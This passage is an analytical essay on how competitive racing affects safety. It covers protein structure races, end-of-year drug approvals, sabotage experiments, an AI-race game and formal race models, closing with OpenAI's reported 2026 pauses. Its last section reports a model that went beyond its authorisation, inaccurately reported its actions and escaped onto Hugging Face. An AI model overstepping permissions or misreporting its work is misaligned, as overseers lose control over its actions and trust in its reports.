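Structural genomics groups fitted that description. Governments funded these consortia to solve a wide variety of structures and make later discoveries easier. Only 19% of their 4,219 structures in the sample had an accompanying paper, compared with 83% for other laboratories. The two did about equally good work on the least promising proteins, but from low to high potential, quality fell by about 0.26 standard deviations in the structural genomics groups and 0.65 in the other laboratories. If promising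 proteins were just harder, quality should have fallen as steeply in both.

Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this estimate conservative because the structural genomics groups published some papers and may also have felt some pressure. The comparison assumes that hidden difficulty rises with potential in the same way for both sets of scientists. That assumption may not quite hold, because the structural genomics groups worked on smaller and less studied proteins. The data on speed are weaker than the data on quality because they leave out the months a team spends growing its crystals.

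Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly varied how likely it was that someone else was working on it. Scientists told that a rival was likely expected to take 11 months, compared with 17 for those told that one was unlikely, yet they scored only 3.4% lower on planned quality checks. They may have expected to save time on something the survey didn't list, or they may have overestimated how careful they would be in a hurry. Only about a tenth of those invited answered, but a larger survey found similar responses in most of the other sciences it covered.

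Rushing did get structures to other scientists sooner, and a rough shape is often enough to understand what a protein does. But drug designers need a resolution of about 2.5 ångströms or better, which 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories didn't reach. Later teams made up about three-quarters of the lost quality, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The upper figure probably overstates the cost of racing, because it counts every repeated structure, including those no better than the original.

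### Drug approvals before the holidays

People also rush when they have no rival to beat. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined several thousand drug approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia. Regulators issued 18.64% of them in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose at the end of other months. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the US, and before the Lunar New Year only in China, Japan and South Korea.

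Cohen and colleagues know of no country that judges its regulators on how many drugs they approve by the end of the year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports its output for a year ending in September. Cohen and colleagues conclude that officials were finishing pending work before a natural break.

To find out whether this affected safety, the researchers counted the adverse effects that doctors, patients and manufacturers later reported, comparing drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports in both the US and the European Union. The European estimate is more precise, with a plausible range of roughly 6% to 32%. The American range runs from no increase to about 50%.

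Cohen and colleagues found that December drugs were no more novel than others, either in their chemistry or in their biological target. The American result also remained after adjusting for market size and for whether the drug had priority review. These checks make it less likely that the December drugs were different from the start, as they might be if regulators saved their most complicated cases for the end of the year.

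Companies could also have timed their riskier applications to arrive when officials were busy. The FDA aimed to decide ordinary applications within ten months and priority ones within six, so a company that wanted a December decision would have applied in February or June. The researchers used application dates to identify the drugs the FDA would have approved in December if it had always taken exactly as long as these targets allowed. Those drugs had no more adverse effects than others. The extra reports were associated with the month of the FDA's actual decision, which is good evidence against strategic timing.

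It is weaker evidence against selection by the regulators. An official may postpone a doubtful application until December even if the drug is chemically ordinary, and the researchers couldn't observe every reason for doubt. They found that in years when December had an unusually large share of approvals, December drugs later had more reports on average. In the US, a share nine percentage points higher was associated with about 10% more reports per drug. Either hurried reviews or a larger backlog of doubtful cases would produce this pattern.

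Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They get the lower figure by taking 77 December approvals a year, with 20% more reports each, and counting 7.6% of the extra reports as deaths. They assume that the rush caused all the extra reports and that the drugs caused the deaths. They also leave out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, so they don't claim to know whether the rush did more harm than good overall.

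Official deadlines may have similar effects. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that FDA decisions piled up before the agency's review deadlines and that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems. An earlier study, reported in the trade magazine MM+M, found serious problems with 14% of the 97 drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, compared with 3% of 216 others. That is about 14 drugs compared with 6 or 7, so a few cases could change the comparison considerably. Later researchers have also questioned how robust these findings are.

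Cohen and colleagues think that a regulator in a hurry finds approving a drug more attractive than rejecting it, because everyone can see how many drugs an agency has approved, while the harm from a bad one may take years to appear. A company that releases an AI model early has a similar reason to be optimistic about its tests.

### Rank without pay

Employees at Meta and Amazon may have padded their AI use for status or out of fear for their jobs. In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013) removed the fear of job loss. They paid 585 French students a flat wage of about one euro per round to turn numbers into letters, a task they chose because it was boring. In each two-minute round, the students worked in a new group of three and could stop at any time to read a magazine.

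Students who learned nothing about the others solved 23.15 items per round on average. Those who saw their rank at the end of each round solved 28.84, or 25% more, although their rank didn't affect their pay. The share of rounds in which a student did no work fell from 7.8% to 0.6%.

In other sessions, students could spend part of their wage after the work was done. Some could buy points to raise their own score, and others could pay to lower a colleague's score anonymously. Each point cost 5% of the round's wage. In any one round, 15% bought points for themselves and 7% paid for sabotage, but over ten rounds about 35% in each group did so at least once. When the researchers showed a gold medal on the screen for the best performer and a donkey's hat for the worst, the share who sabotaged someone at least once rose to 51%.

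Sabotage reduced output mostly by discouraging people. In the version without medals, students who knew sabotage was possible solved an average of 25.51 items, 3.33 fewer than those who only saw their rank. The sabotage itself removed another 0.42 items. Together, these losses cancelled about two-thirds of the gain from ranking. Buying points for themselves had little effect on how much real work students did.

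Saboteurs aimed mainly at the person ranked just above them or tied with them, and they were more likely to strike after someone had sabotaged them, so confusion or general spite is an unlikely explanation. Students whose whole group came from the same school sabotaged each other less but inflated their own scores more. Colleagues in a company may do the same if loyalty stops them from damaging each other's work but not from exaggerating their own.

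A manager can't use the experiment to predict how much employees would cheat. Students could cheat by pressing a button and faced no punishment, while an employee who corrupts a colleague's data risks dismissal. But employees also usually have more to gain than a medal on a screen. The program also rejected wrong letters, so students couldn't go faster by being less accurate. The 25% gain may therefore overstate what a ranking would do for work that people can do badly without anyone noticing.

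### When more contestants help

Software contests provide the best evidence in favour of competition. Adding contestants lowers each one's chance of winning, so they may try less hard, but it also gives the organiser more chances of an exceptional answer. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) found both effects in 9,661 contests. The loss of effort mattered more for fairly predictable problems. When it was very uncertain which approach would work, additional contestants discouraged each other less and improved the overall result.

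Adding entries helps more when results are more uncertain, because the luckiest entry then scores higher. As with the variants on Arena, going from 2 entries to 10 raises the best score by about one standard deviation, σ, through luck alone. If everyone's effort also falls by 3 points, the best score drops by about 2 points when σ is 1 but rises by about 7 when σ is 10.

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) studied 2,775 contestants randomly assigned across 755 programming contests. Most did worse when they faced more competitors, but the most skilled did better. According to Innovation Growth Lab, the weakest barely reacted, probably because they had little chance of a prize anyway. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* explains how a strong contestant can benefit from more competitors. In a larger field, the strongest rival is likely to be better, so someone who could have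 won easily has to work harder.

*When Rivalry Backfires* (2025) analysed 16,846 programmers and found that they performed better on average when they were drawn against people with whom they had a history of rivalry. Facing a rival helped the more skilled programmers most and harmed the less skilled ones.

Hiring exceptional researchers does not necessarily protect AI companies from the harms of internal contests, because people respond to a contest according to how good they are compared with the other contestants. A researcher who would be the strongest at most companies may be average at OpenAI and respond to a crowded contest as average programmers do. An AI company also pays every team's salaries and compute bills, whereas the organiser of a programming contest pays for prizes but not for the losers' time. If ten teams compete, the best result therefore has to be good enough to justify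 paying for the nine that failed.

### Which findings carry over to AI teams

Hill and Stein expect their result to hold in other fields where researchers agree on which projects are promising, lose a lot by coming second, and improve quality through steady work. Work on a company's next flagship model meets the first two conditions, since everyone knows the model matters and a team that loses its place on it may also lose compute. Testing that model for faults also rewards steady work, because more days of searching find more faults. Inventing a new training method often doesn't, since success may depend on a sudden insight. Rivalry is therefore most likely to do harm in the final testing of the most important models and to help when several teams are trying out uncertain ideas.

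Structural biologists once had a custom that when a laboratory announced it had crystallised a protein, others usually left it to finish the structure. Laboratories competed to crystallise the protein, which was the uncertain part, and the winner could then work carefully on the structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarce, because nobody could enforce it.

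A research manager can let teams compete to show that an idea works, then give one of them the slot and enough time to test the result. The manager can also reduce the penalty for losing by giving the second team credit and some compute. Some scientific journals have similarly promised to treat papers that came second like any others. In the worked example above, raising the value of second place from nothing to 80% of the value of first place increased the time spent on the work from less than 5 months to 12. But a company can't give its team extra time when a competitor is about to launch. The protein laboratories were separate institutions, so their race was more like competition between companies than a contest between two teams under one manager.

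Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank" for drugs approved just before a holiday, which the regulator would review once more before they went on sale. An AI company could do the same with any model that passes its release gate in the few days before a planned launch. The delay would hurt the company more than it hurts a regulator, which doesn't lose customers to a faster agency. A second review would still help when the company set the launch date for its own convenience.

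The size of these effects doesn't carry over to AI. A 20% rise in reports about drugs can't be used to estimate how many more faults a rushed AI model will have, and no archive measures the safety of every model in the same way, as the Protein Data Bank does for the quality of protein structures. Developers choose many of their own safety tests and decide how much to publish. Nobody can repeat Hill and Stein's comparison for AI models until an outside body applies common tests that developers can't train for.

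Mistakes in AI also have different consequences. A poor protein structure mostly wastes other scientists' time and money, and a later team can replace it. OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but people had already acted on its advice. If anyone can download a faulty model, the developer can publish a better version but can't take back the copies.

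## AI races in a behavioural experiment and in formal models

Protein scientists and drug regulators work under some of the same pressures as AI developers, but they aren't racing to build AI. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had paid participants take part in a simulated AI race. Economists and philosophers have also used mathematical models to work out what self-interested developers would do under given rules. The mathematics is exact, but its conclusions depend heavily on those rules.

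### Safe or Unsafe

Participants joined online through Prolific, a service that recruits people for studies. Each played a company developing a technology, and a stranger played its rival. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also brought a higher immediate payoff. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6.

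From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody knew when the race would end. The player with more steps then won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was

maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe,

with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the experiment. Under the 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser faced no setback. The screen showed both players' last moves, earnings, risk and progress.

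Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected each person's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time under the 60% maximum and 56.4% under the 90% maximum. If the maximum risk had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 84% of the time (p = 0.84).

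After seeing these results, the researchers added the 10% version, in which people chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. However, this version had a different mix of participants. South Africans made up 69% of them, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and risk appetite and allowed for similarities within pairs.

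The maximum risk may have mattered so little partly because a single Unsafe move is enough to beat someone who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race, the average length under the rules, a player who makes one Unsafe move wins by half a step. Under the 60% maximum, that player has only a 6.7% chance of a setback and can expect about 103 units, compared with 59 each if both always play Safe. Under the 90% maximum, the player can still expect 99. But if both always play Unsafe, each can expect only 27 units under the 60% maximum and 7 under the 90% maximum, so the temptation to play Unsafe can leave both much worse off than if they had always played Safe.

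### The rival's last move

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. They had not preregistered these analyses, so the results are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

The researchers used logistic regression, which reports its results in log-odds. If someone chooses Unsafe with probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). A coefficient of b adds b to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^b. For example, a coefficient of 0.640 multiplies the odds by 1.9, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%.

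The table gives the coefficients for the two predictors most relevant here. The first two columns of results differ only in whether the regression includes the player's first-round choice. The third uses the type of regression the researchers registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline tendency to choose Unsafe.

| Predictor of an Unsafe choice | Without first-round choice | With first-round choice | Registered type of regression |
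|---|---|---|---|
| Rival has just chosen Unsafe | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Being one step further ahead | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

People were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the registered type of regression, the estimate falls by more than half and its p-value is just above 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Some of the link may therefore come from pairs that chose Unsafe often throughout. But the researchers matched strangers at random, so a pair may have developed that tendency because its members reacted to each other. If so, the estimate in the third column leaves out part of the effect it should measure.

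The evidence on falling behind is much weaker, and the paper's title overstates it. The coefficient of −0.296 means that being one step further behind raises a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 57%, but it passes the threshold in only one of the three regressions. It also applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. When a player has just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the same regression gives an estimate of +0.170, so being further ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play. A simpler regression, which assumes position matters equally after every combination of moves, also gives a small positive estimate.

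The estimated link between a player's last move and their next choice also depends on the method. The main regressions showed no clear link. In the registered type of regression, people who had just chosen Unsafe were much less likely to choose it again (−0.620, p < 0.001). Fernández Domingos and Han caution that each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so none of these coefficients isolates the effect of one move on the next.

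The researchers also simulated a population in which players tend to copy successful strategies. With a 10% maximum risk, players who always chose Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, and at 90% it was to open with Safe and then copy. Against an Unsafe opponent, a player using the 90% strategy stays half a step behind for the whole race and loses the prize, but can't suffer a setback. The simulation best fitted the participants' choices when it included a lot of random behaviour, so real people did not follow these strategies closely.

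### Paid participants and laboratory managers

Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the size of the risk and observed how people reacted to events within the race. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. Hill and Stein's survey of structural biologists varied how likely a rival was, but it asked about an imaginary project.

A laboratory manager's situation differs from that of the participants, who were 28 on average, played anonymously for about 20 minutes and competed for £2. A manager has a career, a reputation and staff who may object. Higher stakes could make managers more careful, but they could also make losing harder to accept. Unlike the participants, managers can talk to their rivals or sign agreements with them. Participants could read their exact risk on the screen, while a manager has to estimate the danger of a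 new model from tests that may miss it.

The biggest difference between the experiment and real AI development is who bears the risk. Participants who chose Unsafe risked only their own money, whereas a dangerous AI model can harm users, the public and competing companies, including careful ones. The experiment therefore measures people's willingness to gamble their own earnings to win, which may be quite different from their willingness to endanger others.

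### *Racing to the Precipice*

In the best-known model of an AI race, everyone suffers from a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, which nature draws at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is

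x − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 2, the range of capabilities is twice as wide as the score a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

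Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, however, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, which costs ε/n on average. The gain equals the cost when

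s = μ/(en).

Teams are fully safe if μ is at least e × n. With five teams (n = 5), μ = 2 and e = 1, s is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%.

If each team knows only its own capability, a similar calculation gives

s(x) = x / (e(n − 1) + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams are safer because they are likely to win without taking risks. For two teams with e = 1, a team with a capability of 2 takes every precaution, while one with a capability of 0.5 takes a quarter of them. Disasters are therefore most likely when even the best team is weak. The overall risk is the average of 1 − s(x) over the possible capabilities of the winner:

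∫ (1 − s(x))·n·xⁿ⁻¹/μⁿ dx, from 0 to μ.

If everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It could then expect s − Δ from winning, compared with s(1 − e) from letting the leader win. It gives up when these are equal, so the leader can stay ahead with

s = Δ/e,

or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With e = 1, a leader who is 0.8 ahead runs a 20% risk of disaster, and one who is only 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk. Averaging over all possible gaps gives the overall risk.

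The table shows the risk of disaster from these formulas when μ = 2.

| Teams | Hostility, e | No capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More hostility always increases the risk or leaves it at zero. More teams usually increase it too, but they can lower it when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. A larger field is then more likely to include a team capable enough to be careful and still have a good chance of winning. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%.

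### What rivals learn from a leaderboard

A leaderboard shows teams how they compare with their rivals. In the model, this corresponds to teams knowing everyone's capability instead of only their own, which raises the risk for two very hostile teams from 33% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm caused by true information. With five teams, the extra information makes almost no difference to the risk.

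Information can also reduce the risk. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. A weak team that doesn't know its rank cuts back on safety because it expects to be behind. If it learns that it is well ahead, it can be more careful.

Real leaderboards also give teams less information about their rivals than they have in the model. They show something like x − s, a team's capability minus its safety precautions, rather than capability alone. A rival who sees a high score can't tell whether it came from skill or from missing precautions. If rivals assume it was all skill, they may cut their own precautions to keep up with a team that is no more capable than they are.

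Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, questioned the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, luck can put the weaker side ahead. If two countries' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time when m is 2 and 88% when m is 20. They found that making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only when m is high. In one of their examples the switch comes at m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

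Their historical cases show both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have slowed that race. The public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 sped up the satellite race, because the Americans learned that they were a close second and gave their own delayed project more priority.

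A leaderboard can make small leads more decisive as well as more visible. If a company gives a whole release slot to whichever model ranks first, a lead of 0.1 may guarantee the win. The company could instead treat close scores as a tie and choose the model with better safety results. Teams would still know just as much about each other, but they would have less reason to cut corners for a tiny lead.

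In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and can't react to each other afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady pace, g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

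The outcome depends on the danger of racing, λ. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent restraint by both firms isn't stable, because either would gain by racing. If λ is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing isn't stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both outcomes are possible, because each firm will hold back if it expects the other to do the same but will race if the other races.

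Firms in this middle range need to know what their rivals are doing. A firm that can hide a new model until release has time to build a lead before its rivals respond. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint breaks down if this delay is too long. Information that makes a one-off contest more dangerous can therefore make restraint possible in a long race. Public leaderboards don't help much, since they usually list models that companies have chosen to enter, not those they are still testing in private.

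The experiment can't show which of these theories is right, because every player could see everything. But participants tended to respond to Unsafe moves by playing Unsafe themselves, much like the firms in the middle range. They were also more likely to switch back to Safe when their rival had just played Safe.

### How much of the haste comes from the prize

AI companies might hurry because they want to beat each other, or because each one bears only part of the harm it risks causing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate these two causes. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their compute to use for capability research, and each devotes 5% to safety. Slower research gives safety knowledge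 more time to build up but also means more months with dangerous systems. A catastrophe at any lab ends the prospects of all three.

If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize. A one-year head start makes a lab 2.5 times as likely as a given rival to win it. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative danger. A racing lab accepts the delay only if

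V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term, Nr, arises because each lab counts only 1/N of the danger its own speed creates. With N = 3 and r = 0.25%, it is 0.75% a month. The second term reflects the incentive to win the prize, and adds 7.5% with κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. A common rule that set the same pace for all the labs would need to satisfy only V ≥ r, or 0.25%, because no lab would gain a head start and whoever set the rule would count the whole danger.

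| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Awarding the prize by lottery ends the contest, although each lab still ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. That alone removes 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk that separate racing from the common rule, or 91%. But the contest and the ignored danger reinforce each other, so the share attributed to the contest depends on which one Gan removes first. If labs first have to count all the danger from their own research but still compete for the prize, the risk falls from 75% to 33%. Ending the contest after that closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe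 instead of 75%, ending the contest first closes 69% of the gap, and the average is 44%.

Even these figures are not estimates of what drives real companies. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend 50% of their compute on capability research and then chose κ to produce that result. In the model, discounting and the shared danger could explain only a small part of such haste, so the rest has to come from the contest. If real labs hurry because they need revenue or think their rivals are less careful, Gan would be wrongly attributing that haste to the desire to win the prize.

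The comparisons between policies are more useful. If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Raising every lab's safety spending to 25% of compute lowers the racing risk only to 54%, because the labs cancel part of the benefit by speeding up their capability research. With a common rule on speed as well, the same safety spending lowers the risk to 4%.

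In this model, labs would also slow down to the common rule's pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would move all of them closer to the same danger. Real publications are delayed and incomplete, so they would have a smaller effect.

### When more resources make a race safer

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Putting more resources into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, but leaves less for safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

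In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that builds it, yet firms still race. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

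Suppose winning is worth 20 to a firm, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the risk of catastrophe is 25%. The expected value of achieving AGI is then 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 100 = −10. A firm that stays out while others race can expect −25. If it joins with a one-in-five chance of winning, it can expect −22. Joining is therefore better unless the firm's entry raises the risk by about three percentage points or more, although every firm would prefer that nobody raced.

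More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. They also lower the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives if there are fewer firms than the critical number, but raise it if there are more. This may be because a firm with something to gain from AGI has a reason to spend part of the extra money on making it work safely, whereas being first matters more in a crowded race that nobody would have chosen. A limit on compute could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms, and subsidies could do the same in one with many. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.

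The researchers also found that if one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too, which can benefit all of them. In Gan's model, however, rivals may respond to a small slowdown by speeding up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each lab would keep if it lost.

Other assumptions can reverse even the finding that more competitors mean more danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players whose unsafe activity threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger begins with two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 model, so the disagreement comes from the assumptions rather than from rival schools of thought.

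| Model | Assumptions that drive its results |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams choose their safety once, the highest score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Two countries compete, and luck can give victory to the weaker one |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms can keep changing speed, and safety knowledge grows at a rate they can't affect |
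| Gan | Each lab keeps the same research share throughout, the danger ends with the takeoff, and the pull of the prize explains whatever haste is left over |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Being first is extremely valuable, speed and safety compete for the same resources, and a catastrophe harms every firm |
| Polborn | Disaster depends on an unknown threshold, and the most reckless player determines which levels of danger are stable |

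### Two teams with the same manager

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the most capable team wins in all three information scenarios. Everyone cuts safety to get ahead, but the order stays the same. A manager who required complete safety from every team would therefore get the same winner without the risk of disaster. A company can impose that rule on its own teams, though not on a rival company. The manager has to be able to check that teams comply, and a leaderboard that shows only the final score doesn't reveal which team skipped its precautions. A release gate could reveal this if people outside the contest ran it.

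Following the rule would still take time, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out. If another company is about to release a similar AI model, the manager faces the same pressure as any lab in Gan's formal model.

Managers can also affect hostility (e). Two teams in one company usually benefit from each other's success because their members own shares in it, so e should be lower than between companies. It is higher if the losing team also loses its compute or its jobs. In the example with two teams and public capabilities, halving e lowers the risk from 42% to 23%. However, in the tournament model, teams would work less hard if there were no gap between winning and losing, which is a reason to keep some gap.

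The result about resources is harder to apply inside a company. The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model decide for themselves how much to spend on safety, but a manager can give a team more chips and reserve some of them for safety tests. Extra compute therefore need not make a crowded contest more dangerous. If no chips are reserved, the result does apply, and splitting a fixed budget among more teams may leave less for safety.

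Sharing findings immediately is much more realistic inside a company than across the industry, because teams can work from the same code and one team's discovery can reach the others the same day. But researchers will be reluctant to share if someone else gets the credit, as allegedly happened at Huawei. A manager who wants the benefits of sharing therefore needs to record who contributed what.

If people respond to a rival's last unsafe move, as the experiment suggests, managers should act on the first skipped check, before other teams decide they must skip theirs too. The threat of punishment after a failure may not be enough, since raising the winner's maximum risk of losing everything from 60% to 90% did not make participants more careful.

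## Releases and training runs held back in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI cancelled a flagship release shortly before its planned launch, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. Both companies gave safety as the reason. They gave up time in the race without an agreement, which suggests that rivals' haste does not always make developers less careful.

### OpenAI's pause in August

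After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use internet-connected tools, then reviewed the blocked work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had also moved resources to safety.

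Some of OpenAI's delays came from its own rules. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of any model with Critical capability, even if the company has no plans to release it. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, its next flagship, might have reached that level in hacking. The framework did not require a pause, but OpenAI had to move much of the work to better protected systems, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

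Safety and alignment work moved to the new systems first, while many other projects waited. Management set that order, so safety researchers didn't have to compete with other teams, as the Superalignment team had to in 2023 and 2024.

OpenAI may have lost less from the pause than it seems. By September, so many people were using Astra that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company short of chips gives up less by postponing a large training run, because paying customers can use the chips instead.

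### The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later that month. Gangwar (2026) called this "breakneck speed" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October and would have powered ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 28 September the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had scrapped the release.

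Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the shelved model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, added that the model tended to go beyond its instructions without asking for further directions.

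Overstepping authority and hiding it are worse in combination because their rates multiply. Suppose an agent oversteps its authority in 2% of tasks and hides half of those cases, so its user misses a violation in 1% of tasks. If both rates rise by half, to 3% and 75%, the user misses a violation in 2.25% of tasks, more than twice as many.

The overstepping may also have been a side effect of an improvement. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help, and that Jain said it had become more persistent. Customers want an agent that doesn't give up at the first obstacle, but sometimes the obstacle is a permission it doesn't have. A benchmark that counts only finished tasks would reward the agent for getting around missing permissions as well as ordinary obstacles.

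OpenAI could recognise the problem because it had already tested for similar faults. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluations of whether the earlier model respected warnings, deceived users about its coding work, or exploited a honeypot (a deliberate temptation) while working on difficult hacking problems. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research also ran alignment tests. The people with doubts therefore had scores they could compare with the earlier model's, whereas the testers who disliked the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 had only an impression to set against good user figures.

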